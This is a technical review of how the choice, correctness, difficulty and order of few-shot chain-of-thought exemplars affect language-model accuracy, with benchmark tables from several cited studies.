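| Invalid steps about the same problem | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
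| Numbers and wording out of order | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| Wording and numbers unrelated to the question | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |
| Answers only, no chains | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |

They conclude that invalid chains keep over 80% of the performance of valid ones, since accuracy was 39.5% with invalid chains and 48.5% with valid ones. But text-davinci-002 gets 15.4% with no chains at all, so it is fairer to compare the gains over that baseline. Valid chains added 33.1 points and invalid ones added 24.1, or 73% as much. The difference isn't noise, because on the 196 of 800 questions that only one of the two prompts answered correctly, the prompt with valid chains was right 134 times and the one with invalid chains 62 times. The drop was about the same for questions that needed few steps and questions that needed many.

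When the model reached the right answer after invalid exemplars, its own steps were almost always sound. The invalid chains seem to have only prompted the model to write out steps about the problem at hand, which an instruction can also do. Kojima and colleagues' zero-shot prompt, for example, scored 40.7% with the same model.

Relevance to the question mattered much more. When the chains had unrelated wording and numbers, text-davinci-002 did worse than with no chains. Wang, Min and colleagues read 20 of its outputs and found that 15 were off topic, often about stock subjects such as cats and dogs. The exemplars with unrelated chains also ended in the wrong answer to their own questions, so the filter would have removed them.

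Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained on reasoning chains for such problems, scored about 64% with every kind of chain. Exemplars can do little to help or hurt a model's performance on a task it has already learned.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked whether the result holds on harder tasks. They wrote three illogical exemplars for each BIG-Bench Hard task, all with correct answers. In one, "not not True" becomes "not True" because English supposedly does not permit multiple negatives. Averaged over the tasks, code-davinci-002 did best with valid chains, slightly worse with illogical ones and clearly worse with answers alone, though any of the three could do best on an individual task. They tested only one model, and some of the illogical chains still contained useful material. The exemplar about negatives, for instance, begins by correctly stating the order of operations.

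### Why bad steps sometimes do more harm

In other experiments, bad steps in the exemplars caused large losses in accuracy, even though the exemplars' final answers were correct. Zhou, Tao and colleagues inserted extra steps into otherwise correct chains for base-9 addition. Adding 86 and 57 in base 9 starts with 6 + 7 = 13, which is one 9 plus 4, so the last digit is 4 and the carry is 1. The full answer is 154. An inaccurate chain includes the extra step "13 + 8 = 21" after the first sum, while an irrelevant chain might list the world's five oceans instead. Each prompt gave GPT-3.5 Turbo three such exemplars, each with eight correct steps besides the inserted ones.

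| Extra steps in each chain | Irrelevant | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Two | 39.3 | 23.2 |
| Four | 30.3 | 10.1 |
| Six | 26.6 | 6.0 |

With six inaccurate steps per chain, the model did worse than with no exemplars (7.2%). Gemini-Pro, a stronger model on this task, scored 88.0% with clean chains and lost 66.8 points when each chain had four inaccurate steps. Self-consistency raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 46.4% to 61.5% with clean exemplars, but only from 13.1% to 18.5% with inaccurate ones, averaged over the three noise levels.

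The difference from the chocolate experiment is probably due partly to how well each model could do its task without exemplars. text-davinci-002 can solve many grade-school problems without them, so it could ignore the nonsense. GPT-3.5 Turbo could hardly do base-9 addition without exemplars, so it had to learn the procedure from the chains, and it learned their faults too. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model got 40.0% of the family-relation questions right with no exemplars and only 32.8% with inaccurate chains.

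The type of error probably matters as well. The invalid chains about chocolates, cars and lollipops each contain a different error, so there is no common one to copy. In the inaccurate base-9 chains printed in the paper, the extra steps add 8 or 9 to an intermediate result, which a model could easily mistake for a rule of the method.

The effect of faulty exemplars also depends on how many there are. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of faulty prompt. The first kept the correct chains but gave false final answers, which were random numbers for GSM8K. The second kept the correct answers but swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division in the chains. With four or five exemplars, neither kind made much difference. With 40, each roughly halved accuracy on GSM8K and on questions about dates. They suggest that a model relies on what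 it learned in training when it sees a few exemplars, and follows the exemplars when it sees many.

The coin-flip task was an exception. False answers did the most harm there, because swapping "yes" and "no" creates a simple rule that even a model with 8 billion parameters learned. Faulty reasoning chains with correct answers did little harm. This suggests that checking answers matters most on questions with only two options, where the filter is also worst at detecting bad reasoning.

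However, large numbers of wrong exemplars aren't always harmful. *MIR-Bench* (2025) tested 15 models on tasks where they had to work out a pattern from many examples, some with incorrect outputs, and found the models quite robust to the errors. Telling them that some examples were wrong, or how many, usually made no significant difference. The correct examples in these tasks all follow one pattern, so a model can treat the few that don't fit as errors. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the exemplars in a faulty prompt all had the same fault, so the model had no correct majority to rely on.

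### Using mistakes on purpose

The chains that the filter discards may still be useful if the prompt labels them as mistakes. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) proposes exemplars that show a valid and an invalid chain side by side, because invalid chains alone had little effect and model training often works better with both good and bad examples.

When Zhou, Tao and colleagues tried contrastive prompts on their noisy base-9 exemplars, accuracy with inaccurate chains rose from 13.1% to 33.2%. But the contrastive prompt also included one clean exemplar that the ordinary prompt lacked, and that exemplar may account for much of the gain.

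Their own method uses the clean exemplar to repair the others before they go into the prompt:

1. Show the model the clean exemplar and one noisy exemplar, and ask it to rewrite the noisy chain in the manner of the clean one.
2. Do this several times for each noisy exemplar, and keep only the rewrites that still end in the known answer.
3. Build several prompts from the rewrites, sample answers from each, and take a vote.

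This raised accuracy with inaccurate chains to 53.7%, above the 46.4% the model reached with clean exemplars and no voting. Voting alone reached only 18.5%, so most of the gain came from the rewriting. Step 2 is the same filter Shum and colleagues use. It still doesn't check whether a rewritten chain is sound, but the clean exemplar makes sound reasoning much more likely.

*No Need for Explanations* (2025) uses the filter in reverse, to find incorrect solutions. Its exemplars pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, but most datasets have only correct ones. The researchers therefore had older and weaker models, such as Llama 3 8B, answer the training questions, and kept the answers that an automatic check marked as wrong, except for empty and unfinished ones. They conclude that models can learn from such pairs without a written explanation of what went wrong. This saves work, since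 explaining each mistake would take more effort than collecting it.

Training experiments give similar results, although training changes a model's parameters and a prompt doesn't. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) describes models trained on edited versions of 4,618 correct reasoning traces. Deleting, inserting or shuffling whole steps did far more harm than changing the content of individual steps. As the researchers deleted more steps, accuracy fell steadily until the training gave no benefit.

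*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares models trained on 22,222 long reasoning traces with correct answers to models trained on 25,778 traces with incorrect answers from the same collection. The incorrect traces gave most of the improvement in math that the correct ones did, and nearly the same average performance in science and coding. One likely reason is that a long trace with a wrong answer can still have mostly correct steps. A filter that checks only the final answer treats a trace with one error in the last line the same as a trace that makes no sense at all.

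### Correct exemplars that lower accuracy

Suppose every exemplar has both a correct answer and a sound chain. Some of them can still make the model do worse. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, separate two properties that the filter treats as one. An exemplar with question xᵢ and answer yᵢ is correct if

yᵢ = g(xᵢ),

where g gives the true answer to any question in the task. Its utility is

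Uᵢ = R(D without i) − R(D),

where D is the set of exemplars in the prompt and R is the error rate on the test questions. If the model gets 30% of the test questions wrong with an exemplar in the prompt and 25% wrong without it, that exemplar's utility is −5 points. Correctness depends only on the exemplar. Utility also depends on the model, the other exemplars and the test questions.

To separate the two, Qiu and colleagues edited the exemplars' questions while keeping every answer correct. In their simplest task, deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, they would change "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" to "I can't say" and the label from positive to negative. Each prompt had 32 exemplars, and they averaged scores over 100 random selections. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

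| Share of exemplars replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited exemplars, ordinary test sentences | 98.9 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 |
| Neutral facts as exemplars, ordinary test sentences | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 95.1 |
| Edited exemplars, edited test sentences | 62.6 | 77.5 | 79.0 | 79.3 | 85.6 |

With all 32 exemplars edited, accuracy on ordinary sentences was 66.0%, even though every label was correct. The model scored 98.2% with no exemplars. (Qiu and colleagues' discussion gives 98.2% as the starting point of the fall, but their full results show that the score with unedited exemplars was 98.9%.)

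The second row is a control that replaces the exemplars with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east", which are neither positive nor negative. These lowered accuracy by less than four points, so correct exemplars did much more harm than meaningless ones. In the third row, the edited exemplars raised accuracy by 23 points on test sentences edited in the same way.

Qiu and colleagues explain this by treating the prompt as a mixture of two kinds of evidence. Each exemplar has some weight wᵢ in the model's decision, and the weights add up to 1. Let *m* be the total weight of the edited exemplars. Removing one edited exemplar changes *m* to (m − wᵢ) / (1 − wᵢ). With 32 equally weighted exemplars, 24 of them edited, *m* falls from 0.75 to 23/31, or 0.742. The utility of that exemplar is then approximately

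Uᵢ ≈ −[wᵢ(1 − m) / (1 − wᵢ)] × dR/dm,

where dR/dm is how fast the error rate rises as the edited exemplars gain weight. On ordinary test sentences it is positive, so the utility is negative. On edited test sentences the error rate falls as *m* rises, and the same exemplar has positive utility. The researchers describe this as an abstraction, since nobody has measured the weights directly.

The harm also depends on what else is in the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the first eight exemplars lowered the score by half a point in total, or about 0.06 points each. Replacing the last eight lowered it by 24.9 points, or about 3 each. A few unedited exemplars therefore prevented most of the harm.

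The position of the edited exemplars also mattered, but its effect differed between models. With 28 of the 32 exemplars edited, Llama-2-7B scored 72.9% when the edited ones were placed at random and 58.1% when they came last, next to the test sentence. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that small models pay most attention to recent exemplars. But Llama-3.1-8B scored lowest when the edited exemplars came first (85.2%) and highest when they came last (92.8%).

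Editing every exemplar hardly changed the scores of larger and newer models. Llama-3.1-70B still scored 100%, Gemma-4-31B 99.9% and Qwen3.5-27B 99.4%. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Llama-2-70B fell to 87.6% while Llama-2-13B stayed at 97.3%.

### Distracting details in logic and math exemplars

Film reviews need no reasoning chains, so the results on logic problems are more relevant here. For ProverQA, Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to the exemplars' questions and shuffled the premises, but did not change the reasoning chains or answers. For example, if an original premise is that Alice is a famous musician, they might add that Bob is one too. Each prompt had eight exemplars, and the table compares prompts where none were edited with prompts where all were.

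| Model | Easy: original | Easy: edited | Hard: original | Hard: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7 | 80.1 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.1 | 96.4 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.4 | 95.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.0 | 95.8 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.3 | 97.0 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.0 | 97.6 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

The edits made no real difference on easy problems. On hard ones, Qwen2.5-14B lost 6.9 points (Qiu and colleagues report this as a 9.3% drop, relative to the starting score), and even Llama-3.1-70B lost 5.3. The two newest large models lost 1.3 and 0.5 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

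The math results cover only the Llama-2 models. The researchers added irrelevant numbers to the exemplars' questions, such as the weight of some marbles in a problem that asks how many there are. On the more complex word problems, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2% when all 16 exemplars had such numbers, while the 13B and 70B models stayed the same or improved slightly. On simple problems, the 70B model lost 6.4 points and the 13B model lost none, so the effect did not vary consistently with model size. Nobody seems to have run this math test on newer models.

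Unedited exemplars can also do harm when the model copies material from them into its answer to a different problem. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) analyzes GSM8K errors made with a single exemplar in the prompt. The researchers read 180 of 347 cases and estimated that about 60% of the wrong responses came from this distraction. Many of these looked like ordinary slips in calculation or reasoning, and only some had obviously taken a detail from the exemplar.

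Reasoning models do this as well. *From Harm to Help* describes an exemplar whose task is to make two four-digit numbers from the digits 1 to 8 that are as close together as possible. Its solution splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The test question also uses the digits 1 to 8 but is about divisibility by 22. The model reused the idea and wrote that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18.

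The paper treats this claim as a mistake, but it is true if the number uses each digit once. The digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. That difference must be even, so it is 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need four different digits that add up to 7, which is impossible. The model had copied a correct step without deriving it, and checking the final answer can't detect that.

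## Matching the difficulty of exemplars to the difficulty of the question

On GSM8K, long-chain exemplars beat random ones by about six points. This average gain could come from hard questions, easy questions, or a gain on one kind that outweighs a loss on the other. The evidence on which of these happened is contradictory, partly within a single paper.

Fu and colleagues compared eight exemplars with many steps (long-chain) to eight with few (short-chain), and broke down validation accuracy by the number of steps in each question's written solution. The paper's text and chart caption disagree about the results on GSM8K but roughly agree about MathQA. According to the text, long-chain exemplars do about as well as short-chain ones on hard questions and better on easier ones, for both datasets. According to the caption, short-chain exemplars do better on GSM8K questions of up to three steps,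 and long-chain ones do better on harder questions. On MathQA, the caption reports that long-chain exemplars do better on most groups and that short-chain ones have no advantage on easy questions.

Both accounts of GSM8K imply a very large effect on some of the questions, because the overall gap between the two sets was 15.5 points. Suppose half of the questions have three steps or fewer. If the caption is right, the long-chain exemplars led by more than 31 points on the other half. If the text is right, nearly the whole gap comes from the easier questions. The validation set had only 200 questions, so there are probably about 30 at each step count, and a few lucky answers could change the result for any one group.

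Shum and colleagues sorted GSM8K questions by the number of steps they need and compared hand-written exemplars, which they describe as having three steps or fewer, with exemplars of nine steps each. The hand-written exemplars did well on easy questions but badly on hard ones. The nine-step exemplars raised accuracy on hard questions but lowered it on easy ones. A set that mixed exemplars of different lengths did better than the nine-step set.

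Here too, the hand-written exemplars probably differ from the long-chain ones in source as well as length. Fu and colleagues drew both their long-chain and short-chain sets from GSM8K, so if their caption is the correct account, the pattern appears even when the source is the same.

### The mismatch hypothesis

Shum and colleagues conjecture that accuracy drops when the number of steps in the exemplars differs from the number the question needs. This is plausible for easy questions, because long exemplars lead a model to write more steps, and each extra step on a two-step question is another chance to make a mistake. Fu and colleagues have a competing intuition that hard problems contain the skills of easy ones. If so, long exemplars should not reduce accuracy on any question.

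A direct test would use exemplars of two, four, six and eight steps from one dataset, with steps of similar length, and run each set on questions that need two, four, six and eight steps. If the mismatch hypothesis is right, accuracy on each group of questions should peak when the exemplars have as many steps as the questions need. If hard problems require the same skills as easy ones and more, longer exemplars should do at least as well as shorter ones on every group. Each length would need several random draws of exemplars, because one unusual problem can change the accuracy of a whole set. The test should also count the steps the model writes, since under the mismatch hypothesis the errors that longer exemplars introduce on easy questions should come with extra steps.

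The closest work to this test is Ma, Jiang and Huang (2025), *Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to turn a question into a list of operations from a fixed set of 13, such as "select, project, group, superlative". An exemplar qualifies only if its list matches the start of the question's list, so a question with four operations can have exemplars with one to four operations.

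Many exemplars usually qualify, so Ma and colleagues tried four ways of choosing among them. They tested each with the exemplars ordered from easy to hard and in random order. The table gives average accuracy over five datasets, again with Llama 3 8B.

| Choice among qualifying exemplars | Easy-to-hard order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 70.8 | 70.5 |
| Hardest | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| Random | 71.7 | 71.2 |
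| At most one from each level | 72.4 | 69.7 |

(The paper prints 70.1 for the last figure, but the five scores behind it average 69.7.)

The hardest qualifying exemplars are closest to the question in length, so on a strict reading of the mismatch hypothesis they should do best, but they came last in one column and third in the other. Matching still helped, since random qualifying exemplars scored 71.2%, against 67.5% for random exemplars with no matching. The benefit may come from showing the same kind of operations rather than the same number of them. Ma and colleagues also count operations in a model's analysis of the question, and that count may not correspond to the number of lines in a solution.

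### What an average hides

Suppose a set of hard exemplars gains 8 points on hard questions and loses 5 on easy ones. The net effect depends on the test set:

| Share of hard questions | From hard questions | From easy questions | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 × 8 = +3.2 | 0.6 × −5 = −3.0 | +0.2 |
| 70% | 0.7 × 8 = +5.6 | 0.3 × −5 = −1.5 | +4.1 |

The exemplars break even when 5/13 of the questions, or about 38%, are hard. Below that share, they look harmful. One researcher could therefore correctly measure a clear gain and another no effect, depending on how many of their questions are hard. This may partly explain why, in Zheng and colleagues' rerun, long-chain exemplars helped on GSM8K but hurt on easier sets such as SVAMP, though the exemplars used on the easier sets probably also came from a different dataset.

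He and colleagues found a result close to the first row in their experiments with skill-matched exemplars. These exemplars are chosen for relevance rather than difficulty, but the cancellation works the same way. The table gives accuracy on MATH.

| Model | Difficult: random | Difficult: skill-matched | Easy: random | Easy: skill-matched | All: random | All: skill-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
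| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.2 | 35.7 | 87.6 | 81.0 | 53.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.4 | 45.2 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 66.1 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8 | 62.7 | 95.3 | 94.1 | 74.4 | 74.4 |

The smallest model gained 4.5 points on difficult questions and lost 6.6 on easy ones, so its overall score barely changed. Judging from the overall scores, about 61% of the questions counted as difficult for it. He and colleagues' summary table prints the number-theory scores in the column for the MATH average, so it shows a much bigger gain on difficult questions, from 21.9% to 31.2%. Both effects are smaller in larger models.

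The obvious remedy is to give skill-matched exemplars only to the difficult questions. He et al. did this, judging difficulty from the model's first attempt with a fixed set of exemplars and keeping that set for the easy questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 56.4%, up from 52.8% with the fixed set alone. Part of this gain could come from giving the model a second try at questions that went badly. Based on their scores for each group, a second try with random exemplars would have given about 54%, so most of the gain depended on matching the skill. The 7B model's total gain was 1.2 points.

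The result also depends on how difficulty is defined. He and colleagues separately sorted MATH questions by how many attempts Qwen2.5-3B needed to solve them without exemplars: one, two, four, eight, or more than eight. Because the sorting used no exemplars, it favors neither set. Skill-matched exemplars did worse than the fixed set on the two easiest levels and better on the three hardest, and they made the answers longer on all five. When the researchers used MATH's human-assigned difficulty levels instead, the gap between the two sets almost disappeared. A problem that people rate as hard may be easy for a particular model, so grouping questions by human ratings can hide an effect that is visible when they are grouped by the model's own success rate.

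### Which logic problems exemplars help with

A simpler question is whether correct exemplars of any kind help more on hard problems than on easy ones. Qiu and colleagues provide unusually complete data on this. They ran 12 models with no exemplars and with eight unedited ones on ProverQA's three difficulty levels, which differ in how many reasoning steps a problem takes. Each cell gives the gain in points, followed by the two scores. The scores with exemplars are averages over five runs.

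| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +8.7 (71.0 to 79.7) | +15.6 (57.3 to 72.9) | +4.8 (53.0 to 57.8) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +4.1 (92.0 to 96.1) | +12.9 (74.3 to 87.2) | +16.7 (58.3 to 75.0) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +4.7 (83.0 to 87.7) | +3.0 (69.3 to 72.3) | +8.4 (55.0 to 63.4) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +2.4 (92.0 to 94.4) | +5.3 (83.0 to 88.3) | +18.0 (56.5 to 74.5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +1.0 (95.0 to 96.0) | +10.9 (79.7 to 90.6) | +15.7 (62.5 to 78.2) |
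| Qwen2.5-72B | +2.8 (93.2 to 96.0) | +4.8 (82.0 to 86.8) | +15.9 (59.3 to 75.2) |
| Gemma-4-2B | +14.7 (73.5 to 88.2) | +8.6 (67.5 to 76.1) | +3.6 (49.0 to 52.6) |
| Gemma-4-4B | +13.2 (82.3 to 95.5) | +19.7 (65.5 to 85.2) | +8.7 (61.5 to 70.2) |
| Gemma-4-31B | +1.3 (96.0 to 97.3) | +1.3 (90.2 to 91.5) | −1.4 (87.3 to 85.9) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +14.9 (63.7 to 78.6) | +9.8 (59.5 to 69.3) | −0.8 (45.5 to 44.7) |
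| Qwen3.5-9B | +4.7 (93.2 to 97.9) | +3.1 (83.8 to 86.9) | −1.8 (73.3 to 71.5) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.5 (96.5 to 98.0) | +3.1 (89.0 to 92.1) | +5.1 (82.0 to 87.1) |

Whether exemplars help most on hard problems depends on the model. The four mid-sized and large models from 2024, Llama-3.1-70B and the three larger Qwen2.5 models, gained 16 to 18 points on hard problems. The two 2B models gained about 15 points on easy problems and almost nothing on hard ones.

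Zero-shot accuracy is a better guide to where exemplars help than a problem's difficulty label. Nine of the 12 models gained most on a difficulty level where they scored between 55% and 75% without exemplars. The three exceptions are the strongest models, which had little room to improve. The three models that scored below 54% on hard problems gained 4.8 points or less there. Guessing among three answer options gives 33%, so these models had some ability on hard problems but couldn't make much use of the exemplars. Exemplars seem to help most on problems slightly harder than those the model can solve alone.

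Some of the gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. The prompt asks for the answer in JSON, a structured text format, and the exemplars show that format. When an output isn't valid JSON, the grading program takes the first letter that looks like an answer option, so it could mark a correct zero-shot answer as wrong. That would inflate the gains for the small models in particular. The losses for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B on hard problems are small, at one to two standard deviations of the runs. The Qwen3.5 models also ran with their thinking mode off, so their scores don't show how exemplars affect them when it is on.

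*Lost in the Logic* (2024), a study of logic games from the American law school admission test, reports a pattern like that of the 2B models. Good few-shot prompts greatly raised accuracy on easy questions, but some scored far below the zero-shot prompt at the hardest level. The paper suggests this is because logic games can be solved in many ways, and a highly structured exemplar may keep the model from finding a suitable one. The breakdown by difficulty covers only the most accurate prompt for each number of exemplars, so the gains on easy questions are probably somewhat inflated.

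Weak models may also have trouble following the exemplars. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested prompts with up to 128 exemplars and compared the dataset's reasoning chains with chains written by the tested model. The model's own chains worked better, even when some ended in a wrong answer, and they beat chains written by a stronger model. The advantage was smaller for Qwen3-14B than for Qwen3-8B. Chung and colleagues conclude that an exemplar has to be easy enough for the model to follow. If so, its difficulty has to suit the model as well as the question.

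### One exemplar from each level

When the difficulty of the test questions is unknown, a prompt can include exemplars from several difficulty levels. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, split MATH's training problems by their five human-assigned levels. For each test question, they took the most similar problem from each level and shuffled the five. They compared this method with using five random exemplars and with using the five most similar ones, on five models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

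| Model | Random | Most similar | Most similar from each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.9 | 22.1 | 22.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 10.8 | 12.1 | 12.4 |

The full method beat random exemplars by 1.5 points on average. Similarity accounted for 1.2 of those points, and spreading the exemplars over difficulty levels added the other 0.3.

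Vu and colleagues also report that the improvement on MATH grew from 2% on easier problems to 6% on harder ones. These can't be percentage points, because the overall gain was smaller than 2 points for every model. They are more likely relative gains over similarity search, so a model that solves 10% of the hard problems with similarity search would solve 10.6% with their method. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the method did slightly worse on easy questions and about 1% better on medium and hard ones. Both datasets favor the method more on harder questions, but the effects are tiny.

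Ma and colleagues' results for mixed sets are harder to interpret. Taking at most one exemplar from each level gave both their best average (72.4%) and their worst (69.7%), depending only on the order of the exemplars. Under this rule, a question with three operations also gets no more than three exemplars, because qualifying exemplars exist at three levels at most, and the shorter prompt may sometimes be the reason for a gain.

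Mixing difficulty levels looks like a reasonable hedge. It beat an all-hard set in Shum and colleagues' experiment, and none of these studies found that it did much harm. But there is little evidence that it beats a random set from the same dataset, since a random set usually contains several levels already.

### Ordering from easy to hard

In curriculum learning, a model trains on easy examples first and hard ones later. Several researchers have tried this idea in prompts by changing only the order of the exemplars.

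The largest gains come from tasks without reasoning chains. In *Let's Learn Step by Step*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked five people, from undergraduates to professors, to rank a set of exemplars by difficulty, then sorted the exemplars from easiest to hardest by average rank. The tasks were classifying citations, judging how two sentences from scientific papers relate, and extracting information from scientific text. Compared with random order, the easy-to-hard order raised the average F1 score from 41.2 to 47.2 for Mixtral-8x7B, from 39.4 to 43.2 for Llama 2 70B and from 46.6 to 50.3 for Qwen1.5-72B. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the same order lowered scores by 7.2% on average.

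The random baseline in that experiment is suspicious. On the sentence-relation task, Mixtral's F1 score was 37.2 in random order and 49.9 in easy-to-hard order, but the random-order score varied by only 0.1 across three random seeds. If order can change the score by almost 13 points, three different random orders should differ by much more than that. The baseline may therefore rest on a single order that happened to be bad. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues retrieved similar exemplars for each test item and sorted them by the probability the model assigned to their labels. Mixtral scored 0.6 to 3.1 points higher with this order than with random order.

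For math problems, Vu and colleagues found no benefit from ordering exemplars from easy to hard. Llama 2 7B scored 4.5% on MATH with that order and 4.6% with shuffled exemplars. This is a poor test of order, though, because most of the problems are too hard for the model however the exemplars are ordered.

Ma and colleagues compare easy-to-hard order with random order for four kinds of exemplar set. Easy-to-hard order gained 0.2 points with the easiest exemplars and 0.5 with random ones, and lost 0.5 with the hardest. The largest gain, 2.7 points, came with the one-per-level sets, where the exemplars differ most in difficulty and so order can matter most. But much of that gain comes from two small datasets, AQuA and StrategyQA, where it amounts to 12 and 13 questions.

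Order matters more in very long prompts. Chung and colleagues put the same exemplars in five random orders and measured how much accuracy varied. On classification tasks the variation stayed low as they added exemplars, but on reasoning tasks it grew. They then looked for a good order by a criterion other than difficulty. They compute an embedding eᵢ for each exemplar, including its reasoning chain, and treat the prompt as a path through these points. At each exemplar the path turns by an angle

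θᵢ = arccos[(eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) · (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) / (‖eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁‖ ‖eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ‖)],

and the aim is an order with a small total angle, so that the content changes gradually from one exemplar to the next.

With 64 geometry exemplars, this raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 75.4% to 80.8%, the largest gain in the paper. The average gain over the original order across the 24 comparisons in the main results is 1.6 points. The original order is a weak baseline because it is only one order, and accuracy varies this much between orders. A better baseline is a path that the researchers deliberately made jagged while keeping similar exemplars close together. The smooth path was more accurate than the jagged one in all 16 comparisons, by 2.7 points on average.

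Chung and colleagues liken the smooth order to a textbook that moves from basic to advanced material. However, the total angle is the same when the path is reversed, so an order from hard to easy is just as smooth as one from easy to hard. Their results show that order matters with many exemplars, but not that easy ones should come first. Running each smooth path in both directions would settle whether they should, with little extra computation.

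## Combining criteria and learning the choice from labelled data

The criteria for choosing exemplars can conflict. Sorting a pool by chain length may return eight problems of the same type, and if the model wrote the solutions, the longest ones are often wrong. One remedy is to apply several criteria in sequence. Another is to drop the criteria, test exemplars on labelled questions and keep the ones that work.

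### The longest chain in each cluster

*Synthetic Prompting* (Shao, Gong and colleagues, 2023) combines clustering with chain length. Starting from two to eight solved problems, the model generates the rest of the pool. Each reasoning chain is a short program whose output is the answer.

1. Give the model a topic word and a target number of steps. Have it write a chain of that length, and then a question that the chain would answer.
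2. Have it solve the new question three times. If at least two answers agree, keep the question with the shortest of the agreeing chains.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Sort the questions into eight clusters by their embeddings and take the one with the longest chain from each.

Writing the reasoning chain before the question keeps the questions answerable. When Shao and colleagues skipped this step, five of the eight chosen exemplars were flawed. One asked for the average of the numbers in a grid without giving the numbers. Accuracy on GSM8K with text-davinci-003 still fell only from 75.3% to 73.8%.

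They also compared six ways of choosing from the made-up pool. Colored Objects is a set of 2,000 questions about the colors and positions of things on a table.

| Selection rule | GSM8K, 2 starting problems | GSM8K, 4 | Colored Objects, 2 | Colored Objects, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.4 | 73.1 | 83.0 | 90.0 |
| Nearest each cluster's centre | 73.1 | 73.0 | 91.2 | 93.6 |
| Most similar to the test question | 72.9 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 94.2 |
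| Most similar within each cluster | 72.9 | 73.2 | 89.3 | 95.4 |
| Longest chains | 74.1 | 74.3 | 92.7 | 97.5 |
| Longest chain in each cluster | 74.7 | 75.3 | 93.8 | 97.3 |

Choosing the longest chains accounts for most of the gain on Colored Objects, where it beat random exemplars by 9.7 and 7.5 points. Clustering then added 1.1 points in one case and lost 0.2 in the other. On GSM8K, the whole rule gains 1.3 and 2.2 points over random exemplars, or 17 and 29 questions, and about half of that gain comes from clustering.

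Clustering may help only when the pool is repetitive. Shao and colleagues also chose eight exemplars from GSM8K's training problems, and both length rules gave 77.0%. Those problems are already varied, so the eight longest probably were too. The 77.0% is 1.7 points above the best result with made-up problems, so there is little reason to make up a pool if a training set exists.

### RoSE and its buckets

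RoSE, which Liu and colleagues designed to avoid uncertain questions, combines similarity, uncertainty and length. It starts with no answers and no pool of questions. As each question arrives, the model writes 20 reasoning chains, and the most common answer wins. RoSE stores the question with the longest chain that reached the winning answer, along with the entropy of the 20 answers and the average number of steps in the winning chains. Shao and colleagues instead keep the shortest winning chain, and neither group tested the alternative.

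For each new question, RoSE ranks the stored questions by similarity to it and splits the ranking into one bucket per exemplar. The buckets range from close matches to questions that have little to do with the new one. Within each bucket, RoSE drops every question whose entropy is more than 1.2 times the lowest in the bucket, then picks the remaining question with the highest step count.

Here is an invented bucket:

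| Stored question | How its 20 answers split | Entropy | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17-3 | 0.42 | 4 |
| B | 16-4 | 0.50 | 6 |
| C | 15-5 | 0.56 | 7 |
| D | 12-8 | 0.67 | 9 |

The lowest entropy is 0.42, so the limit is 1.2 × 0.42, or about 0.51. Questions A and B are within the limit, and RoSE puts B in the prompt because it has more steps. Without the limit, RoSE would choose D, whose most common answer got only 12 of 20 votes.

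If we add a two-step question E that the model answered the same way all 20 times, its entropy is 0, so the limit becomes 1.2 × 0 = 0 and only E passes. The rule then picks a short, easy question over B because four of B's answers differed from the rest. As the store grows, most buckets will probably contain a unanimous question, at least on datasets that are easy for the model. The multiplier then makes no difference, and the rule picks the longest unanimous question in each bucket.

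Liu and colleagues tested RoSE on nine datasets against three baselines, each with 20 votes per question. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it averaged 83.4%, against 80.5% for hand-written exemplars, 80.3% for Auto-CoT and 78.7% for the step-by-step instruction alone. With Llama-2-13B, the averages in the same order were 65.7%, 50.5%, 60.2% and 44.0%. The results varied a lot by dataset. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, RoSE beat Auto-CoT by 9.1 points on AQuA but trailed it by 9.2 on CSQA.

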